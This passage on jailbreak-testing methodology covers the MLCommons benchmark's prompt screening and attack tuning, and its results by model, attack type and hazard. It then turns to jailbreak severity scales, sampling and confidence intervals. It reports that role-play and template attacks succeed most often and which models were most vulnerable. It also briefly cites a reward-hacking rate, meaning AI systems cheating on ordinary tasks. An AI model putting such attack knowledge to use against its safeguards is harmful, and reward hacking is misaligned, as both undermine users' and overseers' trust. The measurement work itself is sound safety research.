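This protection is incomplete in version 1.0, because MLCommons took the base prompts from the practice set and kept only the attack prompts private. A developer might have trained a system to refuse the base prompts without making it more resistant to attacks. The system would then appear safer when not under attack, which would make the effect of the attacks look larger. MLCommons plans to use the private official set for later versions.

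### From 12,000 prompts to 264

A base prompt is most useful for a jailbreak test if systems usually refuse it but are capable of answering it. Maple and colleagues searched the practice set of about 12,000 prompts for requests of this kind:

1. They sent the prompts to twelve varied systems without an attack, and an automated judge labelled the responses as safe or unsafe.
2. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems, which they took as evidence that the request could lead to harmful content. A threshold of one might have let in prompts that exposed a quirk of a single model.
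3. They ranked the remaining prompts in each hazard category by the number of systems that had responded safely, and kept the top 75.
4. Two people then chose 24 of the 75, preferring short, clear and direct requests that would suit many different attacks.

Maple and colleagues left out the specialised advice category. AILuminate's rules allow detailed medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if the response includes a disclaimer, which someone jailbreaking a chatbot will ignore. The other eleven categories contributed 264 base prompts in total.

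This screening is looser than the rule for most topics in GuidedBench, where every target system had to refuse the plain question. It leaves some prompts that a system will answer without a jailbreak, so the benchmark has to measure how often that happens and subtract that rate from the jailbreak success rate.

Most of the thousands of prompts in this kind of test come from applying attacks to a smaller set of base prompts. Version 1.0 reports results for eleven attacks. Applying all eleven to each of the 264 base prompts would produce 2,904 attack prompts per system, but these would contain only 264 different requests.

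### Choosing and tuning the attacks

MLCommons takes the benchmark's attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing its own. Version 1.0 includes twelve attacks, at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, but doesn't cover all seventeen mechanisms. MLCommons excluded one attack from the results because the judge could not assess the responses properly, so only seven categories have reported rates.

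Many attacks have settings that affect how well they work. To choose the settings, Maple and colleagues applied each attack in several configurations to about 15 prompts, generally one from each hazard category. They tested the resulting prompts on three models, had people and AI judges assess the responses, and used the configurations with the highest success rates. They did not reuse the original prompts in the benchmark.

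This separation matters because 15 prompts are too few to rank similar configurations reliably, so one may come out on top partly by luck. If the testers reported its success on the same 15 prompts, they would count that luck as effectiveness. Testing it on new prompts avoids this because the luck doesn't carry over.

MLCommons also intended to keep the models used to create or tune the attacks separate from the models it tested, but failed in one case. One attack used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts, and a compressed version of the same model was one of the eight tested systems. The team noticed only after running the test. It kept both the attack and the system in the results, and warned that the attacks might appear more damaging to this system than they should.

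Maple and colleagues calculated the largest effect that removing the attack could have on the system's unsafe rate. The attack accounts for about one eleventh of the system's attack prompts. If the unsafe rate under attack is the fraction $R$, removing the attack would lower it by at most $(1-R)/10$. A rate of 40% would fall by at most 6 percentage points. The authors found that the change would not affect the system's grade on the benchmark's five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

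That calculation covers only one of the eleven attacks. MLCommons had tuned all eleven on three models, including the same Qwen model, so the other ten may also have an advantage against it, which removing the one attack would not correct. For the next version, MLCommons will check the candidate systems against its records of the models used to generate attacks and judge responses.

### The resilience gap on eight models

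The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, which is how far the safe response rate falls between a baseline run without attacks and a run under attack. Across all eight systems, the safe response rate fell from 88.92% at baseline to 81.35% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The gap is a net change, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely to 10 of 100 base prompts. After an attack, it responds safely to those 10 but unsafely to 15 others. The gap is only 5 points, although the attack defeated the safeguards on 15 of the 90 requests the chatbot had handled safely. Goel and colleagues listed the changes in each direction among the outcomes that MLCommons could report, which would help readers interpret a small gap.

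The effect of the attacks varied widely by system. The three smaller systems, which MLCommons classes as "accessible", had an average gap of about 21 points. Given the overall average, this implies that the five larger systems averaged close to zero. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses less often under attack than without it.

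Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the negative gaps. A system may recognise the attack and refuse. It may misunderstand a disguised request and so give a harmless answer. The judge may also miss harmful content when the response itself is disguised. The first explanation would suggest that the safeguards are working, but the results don't show which one is correct.

The comparison by size is also uncertain, and the authors call it preliminary. The two size classes divide at 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Gemma 4 31B is at that boundary, and MLCommons counted it as large. Moving it to the smaller class would lower that class's average gap from about 21 points to below 16. One of the three systems already in the smaller class is the Qwen model that was used in tuning the attacks.

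The rate of unsafe responses also varied widely by type of attack. Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that impose a structure on the request or the answer 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the baseline for all prompts. The rate for encoding may be low partly because some systems couldn't decode the request. If so, a more capable system could be more vulnerable to the same attack, unless its safety training covered encoded requests.

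The table gives the results by hazard category, averaged over the eight systems.

| Hazard category | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
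| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |
| **All** | **7.57** | **11.08** | **18.65** |

The highest category rate was 13 times the lowest without attacks, but only about one and a half times the lowest under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that systems have the strongest tendency to refuse plain requests about violence and weapons, so attacks can undo the most refusals there. They also note that categories with high baseline rates have less room to get worse.

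The low baseline rates reflect only a few unsafe responses. Each category has 192 baseline responses, from 24 base prompts and eight systems, so a rate of 1.56% is three unsafe responses. Two more would have raised the baseline for violent crimes to 2.6%. That change is small compared with the increase under attack, which would still have been about 14 points. But the table doesn't reliably show whether the increase was larger for violent crimes or indiscriminate weapons.

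### Why a smaller gap is not progress

Version 0.5 reported a resilience gap of 19.8 points for text systems, more than twice the figure in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as evidence that systems have become safer, because the two versions used different systems, base prompts, attacks and judges.

The change of systems alone could have a large effect. Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight systems, and all scored worse under attack. They started from the top 100 open-weight models on a public ranking and skipped any that failed to run. For version 1.0, MLCommons ranked models by monthly downloads and took no more than one per developer in each size class. It planned to test ten systems but lost two when the company hosting them changed its service.

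The loss left three small systems and five large ones. With five small systems and three large ones, and the same average gap in each class, the overall gap would have been about 13 points instead of 7.57. The three small systems that MLCommons tested had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the result from version 0.5.

A fair test of progress would use the same procedure on older and newer systems. MLCommons could run the old attack prompts and the old judge on newer systems, or run the new prompts and judge on some of the original 39 systems. It would also need to check whether developers had trained the newer systems on the old prompts.

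### How selection changes the rates

Because of the screening, the results also can't be applied directly to the original 12,000 prompts. Every selected prompt had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of the twelve screening systems (16.7%), and the ranking favoured those with the fewest unsafe responses among the prompts that met this minimum. The selection procedure therefore largely determined the baseline rate of unsafe responses on those twelve systems.

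In an invented pool of 1,000 base prompts, all twelve systems respond safely to 700, two respond unsafely to each of another 200, and nine respond unsafely to each of the last 100. The unsafe rate for the whole pool is 10.8%. If the tester selects 75 prompts by the MLCommons rule, all 75 come from the group of 200, and their unsafe rate is 16.7%.

Now suppose that the pool has 500 prompts that every system handles safely, 200 that each get two unsafe responses and 300 that each get nine. The pool's unsafe rate is 25.8%, but the selected prompts still have a rate of 16.7%, so their rate doesn't show how much the two pools differ.

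The eight systems in the benchmark had a baseline rate of 11.08%, below the minimum for the selected prompts on the twelve screening systems. The eight benchmark systems may be safer than those twelve. Some prompts may also have passed the screen by chance, or because the judge wrongly labelled a safe response as unsafe, and a second run would not repeat all of those errors.

The effect of screening on the resilience gap is harder to predict. Screening removes prompts that most systems already answer, which leaves more room for attacks to increase unsafe answers. It also removes prompts that all or nearly all systems refuse, which may include some of the most serious requests. Attacks might work less well on those prompts, or they might overcome even these more consistent refusals. MLCommons could measure the effect by also running its attacks on a random sample of the 12,000 prompts.

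The people who made the final selection also preferred short, grammatical requests that attacks could easily transform, while real users may write long or confused ones. When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, MLCommons replaced it with a valid prompt from another attack in the same category. This avoids blaming or crediting a system for a broken prompt, but it also leaves out the failures to produce a usable prompt that a real attacker would face.

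Tuning an attack has a similar effect on the success rate. If ten configurations of an attack succeed between 5% and 40% of the time, with an average of 20%, a tester who picks the best will report a figure near 40%. That is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who has done the same tuning, but much too high for someone who finds the attack online and uses its default settings.

A tuned attack may also fall short of what a determined attacker could achieve. MLCommons tuned its attacks on three models and then used them on other systems, where different settings might have worked better. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval adapted prompts to the target system and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Methods that worked well on one system often worked less well on another. The MLCommons success rates therefore apply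 to strong, known attacks that were prepared in advance and not adapted to each target.

Readers can still use the benchmark to compare systems, even though its prompts were selected. All eight systems received base prompts from the same screened set, and a difficult set can reveal differences that a random sample of mostly refused requests would miss. But the comparison is less fair to a system that resembles the models used for tuning, and readers can't use the 18.65% figure to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use.

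### Results that MLCommons withheld

MLCommons published each system's overall grade and resilience gap, but gave results by hazard category and by attack category only as averages across systems. For example, attacks raised unsafe responses about weapons by 14.20 points on average, but readers can't tell which system was most vulnerable in that category.

Such details could help an attacker choose a system. The danger is greater with open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. MLCommons therefore treated publication as irreversible and considered the worst harm each result could realistically cause. It looked at how severe, widespread and reversible that harm could be, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials.

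MLCommons expects never to publish results for indiscriminate weapons in more detail than the average across systems. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny, but MLCommons expects to publish results for each system in future, after child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

MLCommons has not yet published systems' results by hazard. It will publish them only with margins of error, a condition that one of its member organisations suggested because results this sensitive should be accurate. Version 1.0 of the benchmark could not meet this condition in any category. The judge's error rate was above the benchmark's target, and the judge gave only a verdict of safe or unsafe, with no measure of confidence. Any margin of error would have covered chance variation between prompts but not the judge's mistakes.

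There were also too few base prompts, since the attacks repeatedly transformed the same 24 in each category. Changing the verdict on one base prompt would move a system's baseline rate in that category by 4.2 percentage points. Without a margin of error, a buyer could easily mistake a difference of one or two responses for a real difference between systems.

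## Giving priority to the most serious cases

Each of the eleven hazard categories in the MLCommons benchmark had 24 base prompts, so a request about indiscriminate weapons counted as much towards the overall rate as one about defamation. MLCommons (2026) also lists balanced coverage of its attack taxonomy among its priorities. Equal shares make categories easy to compare, but they ignore severity, which is how much harm a successful jailbreak would enable. Testers and developers can give severe cases priority in four separate decisions:

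- how many prompts each category gets;
- how many attempts each prompt gets;
- which responses people read, rather than leaving them to an automated judge;
- which failures developers fix first.

Giving priority to serious cases can distort the reported success rates. If a tester allows ten attempts on each severe prompt and one on each ordinary prompt, the severe rate may be higher only because of the extra attempts. The tester can avoid this by also reporting the severe rate after one attempt.

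Human review can also mislead if experts read only the responses that an automated judge flagged. Suppose the judge flags 5 of 1,000 responses to severe prompts as successful jailbreaks. Experts who read those five will catch any false alarms, but they won't find successes that the judge missed among the other 995. Two missed successes would raise the rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. Experts should also read a random sample of the responses to severe prompts that the judge marked safe, or all of them if there is time.

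### Two scales for rating a known jailbreak

In 2026 two organisations published draft scales that help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Both cover only cyberattacks. Anthropic published the earlier one after the US government shut down access to its model Claude Fable 5 within days of launch. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes the shutdown to an alleged jailbreak that worked on a narrow range of cyber tasks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by 3 July the model was back in service and Anthropic had published its draft. The company wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for the risk that a given jailbreak poses.

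Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

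A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

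The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbreak produces many results and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, it scores lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. This makes the scale stricter than the FORTRESS rubrics, which don't measure whether an answer is correct.

Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks, or if a single output is alarming enough. For example, the last reason could apply to an unreliable jailbreak that once revealed an unknown critical flaw in common software.

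The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. It scores almost the same four factors from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't be rated high just because it is easy to find.

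The table shows how the two drafts define the ends of each range.

| Component | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum, as described by Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools. 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
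| **Breadth or scope** | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: works on more targets, tasks or types of attack | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| **Ease of weaponisation or deployment** | Higher: the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI | 0: a knowledgeable person must steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
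| **Discoverability or ease of discovery** | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full score: already public, or nearly as easy to find | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. The similarity between the drafts is weak evidence that either is right, since Anthropic helped found the Forum and may have influenced its framework. The Forum's "likelihood" describes how easily attackers could find and use the jailbreak, which is different from an ASR. Neither scale includes the share of attempts that succeed.

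Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the Forum's scores as a way to rank successful jailbreaks so that organisations can fix the most serious first. That ranking depends on who assigns the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often with unpublished rubrics, and that one developer may barely react to a finding that another would give its top rating. They argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Both authors have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the process but also have an interest in changing it.

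They propose published rubrics, appeals to an independent expert, and public statistics on how often a developer overrules the expert. Anthropic's draft partly meets the first proposal, but only for cyberattacks. Its rule against lowering the final level also removes one way to understate severity, although a developer could still set the four scores too low.

### From a known jailbreak to a test set

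Both scales rate jailbreaks that someone has already found. A tester designing a prompt set has only base prompts and perhaps a list of attacks, and doesn't yet know which combinations will work. Breadth, ease of use and discoverability are mostly properties of the attack, so they can't help rank the base prompts. Capability gain can, if the tester asks how much a complete and correct answer to each base prompt would add to what attackers can already do.

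The tester gives each base prompt a provisional severity label. After the test, experts can check whether the responses were as useful as the tester assumed, since a weak model may comply with a severe request without giving a useful answer. The labels also need a date and a list of the public tools used for comparison, because a severe request may become routine when those tools improve.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic provides a more direct starting point in the same document, which sorts requests into four categories:

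- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which security professionals also do as part of their work;
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign uses, such as debugging.

A tester could use these categories as strata, but they reflect how much a use benefits attackers compared with defenders, as well as its severity. Prohibited uses therefore include both defacing a website and interfering with medical devices, and a tester interested in severity would want to separate those.

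Anthropic expects many requests in the low-risk category to get through but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them, because it would rather refuse some harmless requests than miss dangerous ones. If a tester counts every answer to a low-risk request that is normally blocked as a serious jailbreak, the success rate will exaggerate the danger.

Testers working on weapons, fraud or self-harm need a severity scale for those subjects. For any subject, they also need an estimate of how common each kind of request is, how often the system is likely to fail and how much each prompt costs to test.

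A large prompt set can help assessors rate an attack's severity, because they have to try the attack on many different requests to score its breadth. The nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biological threats. A tester with only four requests in a domain could apply this rule, but changing one verdict would often change the result.

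### How many prompts each stratum needs

Suppose a tester can run 5,000 prompts and divides harmful requests into ordinary and severe. Severe requests make up 2% of the population. The tester expects, from earlier work, that the system will fail on about 2% of ordinary prompts and 0.5% of severe ones.

The standard rule for dividing a sample between strata is

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{c_h}}.$$

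Here $n_h$ is the number of prompts in stratum $h$. The population weight $W_h$ is the stratum's share of all requests of interest, $p_h$ is its expected failure rate, and $c_h$ is the cost of testing and judging one prompt. The rule assigns more prompts to a stratum that is common, has a failure rate closer to 50% or is cheap to test.

The rule follows from the way testers calculate the overall rate. They multiply each stratum's measured rate, $\hat{p}_h$, by its population weight and add the results:

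$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\hat{p}_h.$$

If the prompts are independent, the variance of this estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The rule gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed total cost. When all prompts cost the same, the calculation gives 0.98 × 0.140 = 0.137 for ordinary requests and 0.02 × 0.071 = 0.0014 for severe ones. The severe stratum therefore gets about 1% of the test, or 51 of every 5,000 prompts. If experts have to read the severe responses and this makes each one four times as expensive, the severe share falls by about half, to roughly 26 prompts.

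With 51 prompts and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the tester has a 77% chance of seeing no severe failures. The result is even worse if the tester estimates $p_h$ from a small pilot that finds no severe failures, because the estimate is then zero and the rule assigns no prompts to the severe stratum.

This allocation is the best one for estimating the overall rate, because severe requests have almost no effect on that rate. To estimate the failure rate on severe requests, the tester has to set a separate precision target for that stratum before dividing up the remaining prompts. One possible target is a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 0.5%, which requires 598 independent prompts. If a rate of 0.1% would already be unacceptable, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate requires 2,995.

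Meeting such a target reduces overall precision only slightly. If the tester uses 1,000 severe prompts instead of 51, the expected 95% confidence interval for the overall rate widens from about ±0.38 to ±0.43 percentage points.

### A test with 5,000 prompts

The tester chooses 4,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 severe ones, and gets these results.

| Stratum | Share of population | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
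|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 98% | 4,000 | 80 | 2.00% |
| Severe | 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% |
| **All, as tested** | | **5,000** | **85** | **1.70%** |
| **All, reweighted** | **100%** | | | **1.97%** |

The raw success rate of 1.70% underestimates the population rate, because severe requests make up 20% of the test but only 2% of the population, and jailbreaks succeed less often on severe requests (0.50%) than on others (2.00%). Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.98 × 2.00% + 0.02 × 0.50% = 1.97%.

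For severe requests alone, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from 0.21% to 1.17% by the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula when failures are rare. In a population of one million harmful requests, 20,000 would be severe. The system would fail on about 100 of those if the measured rate were exact, but the interval allows for about 43 to 233 failures.

A proportional sample would have contained only 100 severe prompts. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures among them is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. The tester would probably have reported a failure rate of zero for severe prompts, and a single failure would have made it 1%, twice the true rate.

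Testers rarely know the population weights exactly, and this uncertainty can matter a great deal for planning even when it hardly affects the overall rate. In this example, if severe requests made up 4% of the population instead of 2%, the reweighted rate would barely change, to 1.94%, but the expected number of severe failures would double from 100 to 200 per million requests.

The overall rate also barely changes when severe failures become more common. If the severe failure rate doubled to 1%, the reweighted overall rate would rise from 1.97% to 1.98%, a difference too small to detect in a test of this size.

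### Choosing prompts that are likely to fail

Testers can find more failures with the same number of prompts by using earlier results to choose later prompts, a method called adaptive selection. After a first round, they might train a program to identify untested prompts that resemble those that succeeded, then select these more often in the next round. Adaptive selection is well suited to finding severe failures, which may be too rare to turn up often in a random sample.

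The raw success rate from such a test is too high to describe the population, because the tester went looking for failures. If the tester knows each prompt's probability of selection, reweighting can correct this. Each failure counts in inverse proportion to that probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

$N$ is the number of prompts in the pool, and $S$ is the set the tester selected. The result $y_i$ is 1 if the attack using prompt $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the tester would select prompt $i$.

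In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts, a program marks 1,000 as likely to succeed. The tester randomly draws 500 of the marked prompts and 500 of the other 9,000. In the sample, 100 of the 500 marked prompts succeed, compared with 5 of the 500 others. The raw success rate is 105 out of 1,000, or 10.5%.

Each marked prompt had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each success among them represents 2 in the pool. Each unmarked prompt had a 1 in 18 chance, so each success represents 18. The estimated total is 100 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 290 successes, or 2.9% of the pool. A random sample of 1,000 would have found about 29 successes instead of 105. The estimate from the adaptive sample is also slightly more precise here, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5.

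That advantage depends on a good prediction. Each success among the unmarked prompts adds 0.18 points to the estimate, nine times as much as a success among the marked ones. If the program misses a whole type of attack, the chance selection of a few unmarked prompts can change the estimate considerably. Testers can limit this problem by giving every prompt a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

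Reweighting is impossible if some prompts have no chance of being selected. The MLCommons screen, for example, ruled out many base prompts, so no weighting of the 264 it kept can recover the rate for the full practice set. Reweighting also requires testers to record the selection probabilities as they go. In a test with several rounds, each round's probabilities depend on the results so far, and the calculation has to allow for this.

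When people choose prompts or attacks by judgement, they usually have no selection probability to record. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, the random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks and the guided ones 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. If each universal jailbreak corresponds to one attack, the success rate on Grok was 6.3% for random attacks and 77% for guided ones.

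The random search estimates how common universal jailbreaks are among the combinations that FAR.AI's software could assemble. The guided search shows what people with some expertise can achieve, which may be closer to the threat from a capable attacker. Pooling the two searches gives 448 successes in 1,500 attacks, or about 30%, but that percentage depends on FAR.AI's decision to run twice as many random attacks as guided ones. The comparison between models is sounder because each model faced both searches in the same proportions. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

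A tester who can't calculate selection probabilities can still use adaptive selection alongside a separate random set. The tester estimates the success rate from the random set alone and uses the adaptive set to find more failures for developers to study and fix.

### One severity score or several rates

A severity-weighted score combines all the results into one number. If $s_h$ is the harm from one failure in stratum $h$, relative to an ordinary failure, the score is

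$$H = \sum_h W_h\,s_h\,p_h.$$

With good severity weights, $H$ measures the expected harm per request. The weights can also guide sampling, because multiplying each term of the allocation rule by $s_h$ directs more prompts to severe strata. In the 5,000-prompt example, a severe weight of 10 would allocate about 470 prompts to severe requests, and a weight of 100 about 2,530.

The best argument for a single score is that people have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A company with 50 known jailbreaks may have enough staff to fix only five this week. Without a score, its staff still have to weigh a rare catastrophe against a common nuisance, but each person may do so differently and without explaining how. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this with ordinary software security, where companies already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to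 rate flaws, and interprets Anthropic's proposal as a sign that AI developers have recognised the same need.

A fixed formula shows which trade-offs a score makes, though they may still be the wrong ones. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, describes a score out of 10 with four components, each between 0 and 1. The share of vendors affected has a weight of 0.25, and the share of models affected has a weight of 0.15. The share of subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted and the fidelity of its output each have a weight of 0.3. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95.

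A jailbreak that can't be adapted to a second subject gets zero for that component. If it affected every vendor and every model with perfect fidelity, it would score 7.0, almost the same as 0DIN's example, which works in fewer places but for several purposes. A developer might respond to the two quite differently. The formula also has no separate term for the harm each subject could cause, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether the single purpose is making a bomb or writing an insult.

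Reporting separate failure rates for ordinary and severe requests avoids the need to agree on weights. Suppose chatbot A fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 0.5% of severe ones, while chatbot B fails on 1% and 1.5%. If 2% of requests in the population are severe, the two chatbots have equal severity-weighted scores when one severe failure counts as much as 49 ordinary ones. B scores better if the weight is lower than that, and A scores better if it is higher.

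Anthropic describes each CJS level as several times more serious than the last, which is too imprecise to decide between A and B. If a tester used the scale to set these weights and placed severe failures three levels above ordinary ones, a factor of three per level would give a weight of 27 and favour B, while a factor of four, which also fits the description, would give 64 and favour A.

Some results also measure different things and have no meaningful average. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists three rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking (cheating to complete an ordinary task). The first two are the chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt, while the third is the share of runs in which the system cheated without being attacked, so the average of all three, 6.6%,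 would not be the probability of any event.

A combined score still needs a large severe sample, because the more weight it gives severe failures, the more it depends on the severe failure rate, which is the least certain result in the test. In the 5,000-prompt example, a severe weight of 100 gives a score of 2.96, and severe failures contribute 1.00 of that. But there were only five severe failures, and the confidence interval for their rate allows a contribution anywhere from 0.43 to 2.33.

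Scale AI took the simpler approach of ranking models only by their high-harm responses, which amounts to giving low-harm responses a weight of zero. This prevents many minor failures from hiding a serious one, but it also means that a model could produce far more low-harm content without falling in the ranking.

A single score helps developers decide which known jailbreak to fix first, even if its weights are rough, because they can examine each case and override the order. Separate rates matter more for comparing whole systems, because a buyer can't work out the severe rate from a combined score. A tester who also publishes a combined score can report the weight at which the ranking changes. For chatbots A and B, a buyer who thinks one severe failure is worse than 49 ordinary ones should choose A.

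## Confidence intervals, sample size and repeated base prompts

A buyer choosing between chatbots A and B needs to know their severe failure rates, but a test can only estimate them. A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved an estimate from the true rate. The best-known formula works well when there are many independent prompts and the rate is not close to 0% or 100%. Jailbreak tests often don't meet these conditions, because well-protected systems refuse nearly all of the most serious requests and testers usually make several attack prompts from each base prompt.

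### Normal, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

If $x$ of $n$ cases are successes for the attacker, the measured rate is $\hat{p} = x/n$. The textbook 95% interval for the true rate $p$ is

$$\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

The square-root term is the standard error. The multiplier $z$ is 1.96 because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows that distribution.

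The normal formula fails near 0% because it calculates the standard error from the measured rate. If no attack succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could be higher. The same problem occurs at 100%. Suppose attacks really succeed on 1% of prompts. A test with 100 independent prompts has about a 37% chance of finding no successes, so a 95% normal interval misses the true rate at least that often, instead of 5% of the time.

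Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often the normal interval contained the true rate in simulated tests with known true rates. These rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which suits the normal interval better than a jailbreak test would. Even so, with 100 questions the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions.

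The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from the true rate instead. It contains every value of $p$ for which the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

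The centre of the interval is the rate the tester would get after adding about four cases, half of them successes, which moves the centre towards 50%. The term $z^2/4$ under the square root keeps the width above zero when $x$ is 0 or $n$. Both adjustments become negligible as $n$ grows.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

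$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the $n$ cases succeed. If $x$ is 0, the lower end is 0%, and if $x$ equals $n$, the upper end is 100%.

The table compares the three intervals, in per cent.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
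| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 7.1 |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1 to 101.9 | 89.5 to 99.6 | 89.4 to 99.9 |
| 3 of 192 | −0.2 to 3.3 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| 5 of 5,000 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| 1,000 of 5,000 | 18.9 to 21.1 | 18.9 to 21.1 | 18.9 to 21.1 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage when cases are independent, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval whose prior makes all true rates equally likely.

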